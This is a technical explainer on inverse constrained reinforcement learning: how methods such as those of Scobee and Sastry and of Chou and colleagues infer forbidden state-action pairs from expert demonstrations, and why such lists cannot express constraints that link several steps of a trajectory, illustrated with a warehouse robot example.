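# Inferring safety constraints from expert demonstrations: forbidden state-action pairs and constraints on whole trajectories

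## Learning from demonstrations: rewards, constraints and trajectories

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning that uses recordings of an expert's behaviour to infer what the expert takes care never to do. Its main use is safety. An engineer can write safety rules for a robot or a car by hand, but many good rules are hard to express as a formula. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a highway, which should keep a small gap from other cars in slow, dense traffic and a larger one at speed or in bad weather. Skilled drivers judge the gap from experience, and recordings of their driving are easier to obtain than an equation for it.

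The simplest rules concern one step at a time, such as never entering a certain area or never braking too hard. Other rules link several steps. For example, a cook may cut raw chicken and may slice a salad, but not one straight after the other with the same knife. No single frame of a video would show the violation. Rules that link steps are harder to infer, partly because of how the field describes behaviour.

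### States, actions and trajectories

The usual way to describe an agent's task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of *states*, which are the situations the agent can be in, the *actions* available in each state, *transition* probabilities, and rewards. The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state after a given action, and a *reward* is a number the agent earns at each step. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

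One run from start to end produces a *trajectory*, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$. A trajectory that an expert produces for a learner to study is a *demonstration*. As Gleave and Toyer (2022) set out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the probability of a trajectory is a product, with one factor for each choice the agent makes and one for each response of the world:

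$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The total reward $R(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards along the way. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step, which a short task can do without.)

Suppose a warehouse robot has two choices to make. It leaves its dock and passes either A or B. Both routes lead to a junction M, after which it passes either C or D and stops. There are four possible trajectories: AC, AD, BC and BD. Every move is deterministic, and all four trajectories earn the same total reward. The state records only the robot's location, so the state at M is the same whether the robot came by A or by B.

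### Inferring a reward

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximizes a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead uses demonstrations to look for the reward the expert was pursuing. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the central difficulty, which is that a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal. They called this degeneracy.

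A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, since every policy is optimal under it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two more sources of ambiguity. Rescaling a reward leaves behaviour unchanged, and the demonstrated behaviour may be optimal under two rewards that differ by more than scale. Suppose the warehouse robot always took AC. It might earn 1 at both A and C, 100 at both, or 1 at C and nothing at A or B. In the last case, the robot would turn towards A only out of habit, since A and B earn the same.

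How much this ambiguity in the reward matters depends on what the learner wants the reward for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that someone who only wants an optimal policy can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. But Gleave and Toyer warn that some rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well have different optimal policies, perhaps differing only in states that no demonstration visited. More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because behaviour fixes the reward only up to an arbitrary choice of value function (the expected future reward from each state), according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Observing two agents who share a reward but discount the future differently can, in some settings, determine the reward up to a constant.

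### The maximum entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity by choosing the least committed explanation. They describe a trajectory by counts of its features (for a taxi route, miles of each type of road and numbers of each type of turn) and take its reward to be a weighted sum of those counts. Many probability distributions over trajectories reproduce the average counts in the demonstrations. They pick the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as those averages allow. When transitions are deterministic, it has the form

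$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}.$$

The sum $Z$, called the *partition function*, runs over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards have equal probability, and one extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by $e$, about 2.7. The model therefore describes an expert who is good but imperfect and occasionally follows a poor trajectory. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels against $Z$. The model can't determine this constant, but the ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't affect which trajectories the expert prefers.

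For the warehouse robot $Z = 4e^{R}$, and each trajectory has probability $e^{R}/4e^{R} = 1/4$.

Listing trajectories soon becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with the length of the run. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute $Z$ backwards from the end. With rewards set to zero for simplicity, the robot has 2 ways to finish from M, so it has 2 from A and 2 from B, which makes 4 from the dock. This shortcut requires the state at M to be enough to determine what can follow. They fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. The model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's route by distance on 53% of the trips held back for testing, compared with about 50% for a model that chooses action by action, which is a modest gain on real, messy behaviour.

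The formula needs a change when transitions are random, because a trajectory is then partly the agent's doing and partly luck. Gleave and Toyer give a small case. An agent can take a long, certain path to a goal worth 1, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends somewhere worth −100. Multiply $e^{R(\tau)}$ by the transition probabilities, and the lucky shortcut has half the weight of the certain path while the unlucky one has almost none. Leaving discounting aside, the model then predicts lucky shortcuts in a third of all runs and unlucky ones in practically none. No policy can bring that about, since the agent chooses the attempt and not its outcome, and the attempt is worth −49.5 on average. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by measuring the entropy of the agent's choices alone,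 each conditional only on what the agent could know at the time. Their *maximum causal entropy* model also works backwards:

$$\log Z(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\log Z(s'), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a Z(s,a), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Z(s,a)}{Z(s)}.$$

The causal model sums over actions because the agent chooses them, and averages over next states because they depend on chance. The shortcut's weight falls to $e^{-49.5}$, compared with $e^{1}$ for the certain path. Gleave and Toyer prove that the causal model reduces to $e^{R(\tau)}/Z$ when transitions are deterministic, so the simpler formula is enough for the warehouse robot.

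### Constraints, and two rules for the robot

A constraint rules out some of the trajectories that a reward ranks. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) add constraints to the maximum entropy model. They assign zero probability to every trajectory that breaks the constraint and sum the normalizer $Z$ over only the permitted ones, which redistributes the forbidden trajectories' probability among the permitted ones.

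Two rules for the warehouse show the effect.

- **Rule 1.** The robot collects a flammable container at A, and there is an open flame at D. Whoever passes A must not pass D. The rule forbids AD.
- **Rule 2.** The robot collects one kind of container at A and another at B. The first belongs in the bin at C, the second in the bin at D. The rule forbids AD and BC.

| | AC | AD | BC | BD | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
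| No rule | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $4e^{R}$ |
| Rule 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $3e^{R}$ |
| Rule 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | $2e^{R}$ |

The probabilities of one third depend on the model spreading probability over whole trajectories. Suppose the robot instead tossed a fair coin whenever it had two options. Under Rule 1, it would go to A half the time and then have only C open to it, so it would take AC in half of its runs. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the same discrepancy with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. A model that assigns probability action by action gives those two routes 25% each and the third 50%.

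Passing D is allowed after B, and passing A is allowed before C. Because neither rule forbids a place outright, a list of forbidden state-action pairs, the form that the early methods use, cannot express either one.

### Why a constraint is not a large penalty

If we subtract a large number $w$ from the reward of AD instead of using a constraint, the probability of AD becomes $e^{-w}/(3 + e^{-w})$. This is 1.6% for $w = 3$ and stays above zero for any finite $w$. The bigger problem is that the task can change. With $w = 3$, a bonus of 3 for the AD route brings its probability back to 1/4, even though the flame is still there. Under Rule 1, the probability stays at zero whatever the bonus.

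The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example in which a perfectly optimising agent has the same problem. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and crosses a certain state, while the second shortest earns 9 and avoids it. Experts always take the second. A learner can explain this by forbidding the state or by charging a penalty for entering it, for example 1.5. Both explanations reproduce the experts' behaviour, since the penalty reduces the shortest path's reward to 8.5, which is less than 9. If the second path earns only 8 in a new environment, a learner with the constraint still avoids the state, but a learner with the penalty enters it because 8.5 is more than 8. A penalty of 100 would have worked in both environments, but the demonstrations are equally consistent with 1.5.

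An engineer who knows exactly what limit to impose may still struggle to find the right penalty weight. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a weight of 1 on one simulated task produced policies with massive constraint costs, while with a weight of 5 the policies never learned to earn any reward. Sometimes no weight is right. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) analyses the problem of minimising $\cos x$ between 0° and 90° while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. If the limit is 1/2, the answer is 30°. Minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead gives 90° for every $c$ below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0° for every $c$ above 1, which meets the limit but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary. This happens because the problem is not convex; on convex problems, a correct weight exists under mild conditions. Penalties that apply only to the amount of violation avoid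 this problem, though according to *CSPO* (2026) the smooth ones typically match the constrained problem exactly only as their weight goes to infinity.

Liu and colleagues also describe, however, work by Hugessen and others (2024) that combines reward and constraint into a single learned reward. This makes training more stable but, according to the survey, makes the constraint harder to transfer to new settings. Separately learned constraints do not always transfer well either. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint inference tends to recover the states from which an agent can no longer avoid failure, rather than the failures themselves. For a car, these are the states in which it is going too fast and is too close to a wall to avoid hitting it. The distance it needs depends on its brakes, so a constraint learned from one car may be wrong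 for another. Transfer is easier in the survey's example, where the forbidden state stays the same everywhere.

Rule 1 as it stands is a *hard* constraint, meaning that no permitted trajectory may violate it. A *soft* constraint tolerates some violation up to a limit. Liu and colleagues define both through a cost $c(\tau)$ and a threshold $\epsilon$ on its average, $\mathbb{E}[c(\tau)] \le \epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon$ to the lowest possible cost, usually zero, makes the constraint hard, and any higher value makes it soft. If AD has a cost of 1 and the other trajectories have a cost of 0, then $\epsilon = 0.1$ allows the robot to take AD in at most one run out of ten, and the maximum entropy model gives each of the other three trajectories a probability of 0.3. A penalty of $\ln 3$, about 1.1, on AD would produce the same probabilities, so a soft constraint and a well-chosen penalty are equivalent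 for a fixed reward. If the reward for AD then rises, the robot takes AD more often under the penalty, but still in only one run out of ten under the threshold. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for preferences, such as a smoother ride, and object to them only where a requirement is non-negotiable.

### Known constraints and inferred ones

Two research programmes with similar names combine constraints with demonstrations. In *constrained* IRL, the engineer supplies the constraints and the learner infers only the reward. Liu and colleagues put Ding and Xue's 2022 work in this category. That work introduced the phrase "multi-state combinatorial constraints" for constraints whose satisfaction depends on several steps together. In ICRL, the engineer usually supplies the reward and the learner infers the constraints, which Malik and colleagues (2020) call the "do not do that" part of the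 task in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The reward is fixed because of the same kind of ambiguity found in IRL. Many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations, and if both were unknown, the learner could always trade one off against the other.

Fixing the reward does not remove all the ambiguity. Suppose the warehouse robot has shown AC once and BD once. Both runs are consistent with Rule 1, with Rule 2 and with no rule. From the table, the two runs together have probability 1/16 with no rule, 1/9 under Rule 1 and 1/4 under Rule 2, so the evidence leans towards Rule 2, though a single BC run would refute it.

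## 2018 to 2020: constraints as lists of forbidden state-action pairs

The first constraint-inference methods looked for places and actions that an expert avoids altogether, rather than for rules like these two. They relied on the idea that if an expert who prefers short routes takes a long one, something is probably wrong with the short one.

### Cheaper trajectories must be unsafe

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) use the expert's demonstrations to deduce which other trajectories are unsafe. They work with a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise, and assume that the learner knows the cost, how the system moves, and where each task starts and ends. If the expert's trajectory has the lowest cost of all the safe ones, then every lower-cost trajectory that the system could have followed must be unsafe.

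Suppose that AD scores better than AC on the warehouse robot's objective, but the robot takes AC anyway. AD must then be unsafe. Chou and colleagues assume that a trajectory is unsafe exactly when at least one of its steps is. The demonstration shows that A is safe, so D must be unsafe. This conclusion would be wrong if the true rule were Rule 1, because D is safe after B. Chou and colleagues note that their method extends to constraints that don't separate into steps, but all their experiments use constraints that do.

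A computer can list the lower-cost trajectories on a small grid, but a car moving through continuous space has infinitely many. Chou and colleagues therefore use *hit-and-run sampling*, which treats a whole trajectory as one point in a high-dimensional space. The sampler starts at a point in the set of lower-cost trajectories, picks a random direction, moves a random distance along it without leaving the set, and repeats. In the long run, the samples cover the set uniformly.

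To turn the samples into a map of unsafe regions, they divide the space into $G$ cells and give each cell $z$ a variable $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Each trajectory adds one condition:

$$\sum_{z \in \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \in \text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1.$$

An integer program then finds zeros and ones that satisfy every condition. A lower-cost trajectory is weak evidence, since any of its cells could be unsafe. If it has three cells between a safe start and a safe goal, it rules out only the maps in which all three are safe, an eighth of the total. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample lower-cost trajectories that differ from the demonstration at a single point. That point must be unsafe, which can halve the number of possible maps.

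Usually many maps still fit. A cell is unsafe in all of them if the program has no solution once that cell is declared safe. Testing every cell this way finds a set of cells that lie inside the true unsafe set, provided that no cell straddles the boundary and that each sampled trajectory has a point in every cell it crosses. The experiments didn't enforce the second condition, and in one with a simulated car, the test marked some safe cells next to the obstacle as unsafe.

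A learner can be certain that a state is unsafe only if it lies near the edge of an unsafe region. The learner must already know that every other state on the lower-cost trajectory is safe, so the unsafe state must be one step from a safe one. Chou and colleagues prove that a learner can never be certain about states that lie deeper inside the region than the length of the longest possible step. Knowing all the unsafe states along the edge would be enough to avoid an obstacle, but the learner often can't identify them all. Along a long straight edge, for example, no lower-cost trajectory passes through just one unsafe state.

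Their smallest example is a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. A grid of this size has $2^{25}$ possible maps, or about 34 million. The table shows how many maps are still possible after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the demonstrations | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using cheaper trajectories as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three maps differ in two cells, at least one of which is unsafe. No further task could show which map is correct, because every shortcut through one of these cells also passes through the other.

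The grid's cells can also represent quantities other than location, such as slope. Chou and colleagues used one demonstration of a robot moving over hilly ground to recover the steepest slope it would cross. But they call the grid the method's largest shortcoming because it scales poorly with the number of dimensions in the constraint.

The deduction also needs an expert who is close to optimal. In an experiment with people steering in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues counted a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost was below 90% of the human's, and as possibly unsafe if its cost was between 90% and 100%. This experiment had the largest error of all the experiments.

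### Forbidden pairs and dead ends

When several maps fit, Chou and colleagues let the user supply a function that scores them, for example one that favours smooth shapes. In a paper posted in 2019 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020, Scobee and Sastry objected that this leaves open which function to use. They proposed ranking constraints by how probable each one makes the demonstrations. They used the maximum entropy model, which does not require the expert to be perfect.

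Their method starts from a *nominal* MDP, a model of the task without the constraints. This model can be deliberately broad. For example, a model of cars in general might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the speed limit may be 100 km/h, and a particular car's engine may limit acceleration to 4 m/s². The method treats illegal and impossible behavior alike, since neither appears in the data. The nominal model can also describe the same system at an earlier date, in which case the inferred constraints describe what has changed.

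Scobee and Sastry define a constraint as a set of state-action pairs, $C \subseteq S \times A$, none of which may occur in a trajectory. They use three kinds as building blocks:

$$C_{s_i} = \{(s,a) : s = s_i\}, \quad C_{a_i} = \{(s,a) : a = a_i\}, \quad C_{\phi_i} = \{(s,a) : \phi_i(s,a) > 0\}.$$

A state constraint forbids every action in one state, which amounts to forbidding the state. An action constraint forbids one action, such as hard braking, in every state. A feature constraint forbids every state-action pair with some property $\phi_i$, such as being on wet ground. Adding an indicator feature for each state and each action allows state and action constraints to be written as feature constraints too, so "never enter this cell" and "never turn left" can be compared using one score. The union of several constraints is also a set of forbidden pairs.

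To impose a constraint, they delete the forbidden actions from the menu in each state:

$$A_s^C = A_s \setminus \{a : (s,a) \in C\}.$$

Deleting actions can leave a state with no permitted actions. Suppose the exit from A towards M is blocked. A robot at A would have no permitted move, so any trajectory that visits A is invalid, even though the constraint forbids only the exit. Because moves are deterministic, turning towards A at the dock always leads to this dead end, so the method deletes that action too. This deletion may leave another state with no permitted actions, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes. If C and D were both forbidden, M would run out of permitted actions first, then A and B, and finally the dock, leaving no permitted trajectory.

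### Why the best constraint removes the most probability

Scobee and Sastry assume that all candidate constraints are equally plausible in advance. By Bayes' rule, the most probable constraint is then the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ independent demonstrations, the likelihood is

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} e^{R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau),$$

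where $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if $C$ permits the trajectory and 0 otherwise. A constraint that excludes even one demonstration makes the whole product zero. Among the remaining constraints, the product is always the same, because the rewards are known and the demonstrations are fixed. Only $Z(C)$ varies, and a smaller $Z(C)$ means a higher likelihood.

Let $p(C)$ be the probability, in the nominal model, that a trajectory is one of those that $C$ removes. Since $Z(C)$ is the original sum minus the terms for the removed trajectories,

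$$Z(C) = Z(\emptyset)\,\bigl(1 - p(C)\bigr).$$

Adding the constraint therefore multiplies the likelihood by $(1 - p(C))^{-N}$. Among the constraints that no demonstration violates, the best is the one with the largest $p(C)$.

Suppose the warehouse robot's three demonstrations are AC, AC and BC. Forbidding A, B or C would exclude at least one of them. Forbidding D removes AD and BD, which hold half of the nominal probability, so the likelihood of the demonstrations rises from 1/64 to 1/8. If D were at the end of a long detour that the robot would hardly ever take, forbidding it would change the likelihood very little, because a trajectory's absence is evidence only to the extent that the model assigns it probability.

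The same formula also leads the method to forbid too much. Forbidding one more unseen pair can never increase $Z$, so if every subset of $S \times A$ is a candidate, the method always selects the set of all pairs that do not occur in the demonstrations. If the robot had shown AC three times, the method would forbid both B and D and give AC a probability of 1. Given two recorded drives to work, it would forbid every street in the city that neither drive used. Scobee and Sastry call this the trivial solution.

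One way to avoid this problem is to use knowledge of the system to draw up a short library of plausible constraints. Another is to penalise larger constraint sets. Liu and colleagues write this as maximising $\log p(C) - \alpha|C|$, where $|C|$ is the size of the constraint set and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The search is difficult because there are so many possible sets. A 9×9 grid with eight possible moves and two coloured features has 91 single constraints, which can be combined into $2^{91}$ sets, or about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$. Scobee and Sastry instead use the single constraints, which they call *minimal*, as candidates and add them one at a time until a stopping rule is met.

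### Scoring the candidates

To score a minimal constraint, the method needs the share of trajectories that would violate it at least once. The maximum entropy algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues instead computes the average number of times a feature occurs per trajectory. If half of all trajectories spend four steps in a certain cell and the rest never enter it, the average count is 2, but the share of trajectories that visit the cell is 1/2.

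Scobee and Sastry therefore modify the forward pass. For each state $s$ and time $t$, it keeps the probability $D_{s,t}$ of being there, and also the part of that probability, $\Phi_{s,t}$, that belongs to trajectories which have already picked up a given feature. When the agent takes an action that has the feature, only the remainder $D_{s,t} - \Phi_{s,t}$ counts as new:

$$\Phi_{s',t+1} = \sum_{s,a}\Bigl(\Phi_{s,t} + \phi(s,a)\,(D_{s,t} - \Phi_{s,t})\Bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s,t)\,P(s' \mid s,a),$$

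with $\phi(s,a)$ equal to 1 if the pair has the feature and 0 if not. Summing $\Phi$ over all states at the final time gives $p(C)$ for that feature. One pass does this for every feature at once, so a single sweep through the model scores all the candidates.

### Greedy search and its stopping rule

In each round, the algorithm discards the candidate constraints that conflict with a demonstration and adds the remaining one that rules out the trajectories with the most total probability. It then recomputes the agent's expected behaviour under the enlarged constraint set, because forbidding one shortcut makes others more likely.

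Choosing the best set of $i$ constraints is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks $i$ sets so that together they cover as much weight as possible. Here the items to cover are trajectories, and their weights are their probabilities. The problem is NP-hard, but Hochbaum and Pathria (1998), in *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage*, showed that picking the best remaining set at every stage always achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum, about 63%. Scobee and Sastry carry their analysis over. After $i$ rounds, the greedy set removes at least

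$$1 - \left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$$

of the probability that the best set of $i$ constraints would remove. The fraction is 1 for a single constraint, 0.75 for two and 0.70 for three, and it falls towards 0.63.

In a worst case for two constraints, X and Y each remove 40% of the probability, with no overlap, and W also removes 40%, half of it shared with X and half with Y. All three tie for first place. If the search picks W, the next constraint adds only 20 points, for a total of 60%, while X and Y together would have removed 80%. The bound only covers how much probability is removed, so a greedy set can meet it by a wide margin and still contain constraints that do not exist.

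The search also needs a stopping rule, since adding constraints never lowers the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's distribution over trajectories is from the distribution in the demonstrations, and stop when the next constraint would reduce this divergence by no more than a threshold. They prefer this to a threshold on the likelihood of the whole data set because that likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations.

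Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, use the same KL threshold rule and note that the reduction in KL divergence equals the gain in log-likelihood, which they average over the demonstrations. For a single expert with a known reward, this gain is $-\ln(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of the current model's probability that the new constraint removes. With a threshold of 0.1, a constraint must therefore remove more than about 9.5% of that probability to be accepted. Shah and colleagues cite a workable range of 0.01 to 2, which corresponds to values of $q$ from 1% to 86%, so users have wide discretion in setting the threshold.

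### A grid and sixteen walkers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a 9×9 grid. The agent could move in eight directions and had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, with a reward that favoured short paths. They drew 100 demonstrations from the maximum entropy model with the true constraints in place, so the expert behaved exactly as the method assumes. With a threshold of 0.1, the search picked a feature constraint, then an action constraint, and then four state constraints, and all six were correct.

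It missed one true constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal is to the right of the start, so an agent would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. The move's absence from 100 demonstrations was therefore unsurprising, and forbidding it would have removed far too little probability to pass the threshold. The omission is harmless for predicting behaviour on this task, but it could matter if someone moved the goal to the top-left corner and reused the constraints.

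Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging results over ten draws. The method chose more false constraints when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. More demonstrations should reduce false constraints, because a permitted cell that 9.5% of runs would cross has a 37% chance of going unvisited in ten demonstrations but almost no chance in 100. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the chosen constraints were false even though the KL divergence was very small, so a close fit to the data is poor evidence that the constraints are right.

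In the second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into cells one foot square. Scobee and Sastry learned the nominal reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, and considered only state constraints. The method detected an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, but those made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three empty cells.

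Scobee (2020) compared the walkers' paths with the model's predictions under the true obstacle and under the inferred constraints in his dissertation, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The inferred constraints, including these three false ones, predicted the paths better. People passed to the left of the obstacle more often than the reward could explain, and the false constraints shifted probability to that side. Scobee concludes that the algorithm worked as intended and that some unmodelled bias influenced the walkers. But with the reward fixed, the method can only account for an avoided route by forbidding part of it, so a habit or preference missing from the reward will tend to appear as a prohibition.

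### What the method assumes, and what came next

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their formula is exact only when transitions are deterministic. It may still be a fair approximation when chance has little effect on behaviour, but a full treatment would need the causal entropy model. They sketch a stopgap for actions that lead to a dead end with some probability. They assume that the demonstrations include no failed runs, so they delete the failures from the model and rescale the probabilities of the remaining outcomes. The rescaled probabilities describe the outcomes in the demonstrations, and Scobee and Sastry warn against treating them as the real dynamics.

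The method also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. If one run in a thousand crosses a forbidden cell, the likelihood of that constraint is zero and the method cannot learn it, even if the other 999 runs avoid the cell. Someone therefore has to filter out the runs that violate the constraint before learning begins. Scobee suggests relaxing this requirement by allowing for experts who occasionally break a hard constraint.

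The field grew from this paper. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik and colleagues take it as their stated starting point and replace the list with a neural network that scores each state-action pair. Liu and colleagues begin their account of the methods with work that assumes deterministic environments and known rewards, then turn to later work that allows random transitions, small data sets, unknown rewards and several agents.

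The original greedy search is also still in use. Shah and colleagues apply it to demonstrations from experts who share constraints but want different things. In their test, one simulated expert likes walking on grass, another likes rocks, and neither can enter water. The method repeatedly sorts the trajectories into groups, fits a reward to each group, and greedily forbids cells that no one has visited. On a 5×5 grid, its mean squared error on the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum likelihood method. The grouping may contribute little to this improvement, because in a separate comparison over 50 random draws the error was 0.027 with one group and 0.023 with two, a difference much smaller than the spread between draws. Fitting the reward instead of fixing it in advance may matter more.

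In a demonstration on a 6×6 grid, Shah and colleagues' method correctly forbade the water cells, but also forbade some ordinary cells that neither expert had any reason to visit. The learned rewards gave water a negative weight as well, so the model attributed the experts' avoidance of water to both a dislike and a prohibition. Shah and colleagues add that if the threshold is too low, the algorithm will forbid cells that the experts merely dislike.

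All these methods evaluate a trajectory one step at a time. Scobee and Sastry suggest at the end of their paper that their forward pass might support non-Markovian constraints, because it tracks the features that trajectories have accumulated so far. In the warehouse, the pass would compute a probability of 1/2 that the robot is at D, and a probability of 1/4 that it is at D and has been through A. This 1/4 is the probability of AD, the trajectory that Rule 1 forbids. The algorithm already computes the number it would need to score Rule 1, but its list of candidates has A and D as separate entries and no entry for D after A.

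## Which rules a list of forbidden pairs cannot state

Ding and Xue (2022), in *X-MEN*, contrast their multi-state combinatorial constraints with *single-state constraints*, their name for sets of forbidden state-action pairs. In their example, a robot walks up a grid from a start cell to a goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step. With no constraint, it goes straight up. When some cells in the middle are forbidden, it goes around them on either side. Ding and Xue then require at least half of the states in a trajectory to lie in a shaded area, which leaves only the detour on the right. They write that earlier methods cannot handle this rule because those methods mask out actions in certain states.

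A mask over the left side of the grid would also send the robot to the right, but it is a different rule because it would forbid the robot from stepping left once and then spending the rest of a long run in the shade.

Recent work still uses the narrower form, so it matters which rules that form can express. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) covers only time-independent constraints that make each state-action pair either feasible or infeasible. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* defines its constraint as a function of one state, or of one state and one action.

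### The exact limit

Let $F$ be the set of feasible trajectories, meaning the complete runs that the system's dynamics allow, and let $G$ be the ones that a rule permits. Let $U(G)$ be the set of pairs that occur in at least one permitted trajectory. A list of forbidden pairs can reproduce the rule if and only if

$$\tau \in F \ \text{ and } \ \text{pairs}(\tau) \subseteq U(G) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau \in G.$$

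In other words, recombining steps from different permitted trajectories must never produce a forbidden one.

To prove this, suppose first that some list reproduces the rule. The list cannot contain any pair in $U(G)$, because that would forbid a permitted trajectory. A feasible trajectory made entirely of pairs in $U(G)$ therefore contains no listed pair, so it is permitted.

Now suppose the condition holds and the list forbids every pair outside $U(G)$. Every permitted trajectory has all its pairs in $U(G)$, so the list allows it. Conversely, any trajectory the list allows has all its pairs in $U(G)$, so by the condition it is permitted. The list therefore allows exactly the trajectories in $G$.

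Rule 1 permits AC, BC and BD but forbids AD. Every pair in AD also occurs in a permitted trajectory, since the robot turns towards A and leaves it in AC, and turns from M to D in BD. So no list can reproduce Rule 1. A list must either allow AD or exclude a safe trajectory, because forbidding A also removes AC and forbidding D also removes BD. A list fits Rule 2 even less well, because one that excludes both AD and BC keeps at most one of the two permitted trajectories.

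For a similar reason, a list of forbidden pairs cannot state the shaded-area rule if runs can be any length. Before following any route to the goal, however little of it is shaded, the robot could walk to the shaded area, stay there long enough to satisfy the rule, and return to the start. This longer trajectory is permitted and contains every pair in the original route, so the list cannot forbid any of those pairs.

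More demonstrations do not help a learner that can only output a list of forbidden pairs. Suppose the warehouse robot has made 100 runs, which include AC, BC and BD but never AD. If AD were allowed, the probability of never seeing it in 100 runs would be $(3/4)^{100}$ under the maximum entropy model, or about three in ten trillion. But Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would discard every candidate constraint, because each one conflicts with some demonstration. It would therefore infer no constraint and predict AD in a quarter of future runs.

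### Time stamps and short runs of steps

The proof works for a list of anything a trajectory can contain, not just state-action pairs, so it also covers two natural extensions of the list.

A list could forbid a pair only at certain times. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) describes some early logic-based methods as limited to rules that hold at every step or at specific time steps. Time stamps are useful for a rule such as "do not enter D in the first minute". They don't help in the warehouse, because the robot reaches M at the same time whichever way it came. Each time-stamped pair on AD also appears on AC or BD, so forbidding any of them would also rule out one of those routes, just as it would without time stamps.

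The other extension is to forbid short runs of consecutive steps. This works for Rule 1, because the run "from A to M, then from M to D" occurs only in AD. But suppose a corridor of $n$ places replaces M, with the choice between C and D at its far end. A run that includes both A and D is now $n+2$ places long. Any shorter run in AD either misses D, so it also occurs in AC, or misses A, so it also occurs in BD. By the same proof, a list of runs of $n+1$ places or fewer cannot reproduce the rule.

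Formal language theory, which studies sets of strings, has a name for what such lists can define. *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (2017) gives the definition, citing work by McNaughton and Papert from 1971. A set of strings $L$ is *strictly $k$-local* if, for every string $x$ of $k-1$ letters,

$$u_1 x v_1 \in L \ \text{ and } \ u_2 x v_2 \in L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u_1 x v_2 \in L.$$

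If two strings in the set share a stretch of $k-1$ letters, swapping what follows that stretch therefore gives two strings that are also in the set. Equivalently, a finite list of forbidden runs of $k$ letters defines the set. Sets that are strictly $k$-local for some $k$ are also called *strictly locally testable*, and *MLRegTest* (2023) points out that a string can be checked by looking only at windows of $k$ letters.

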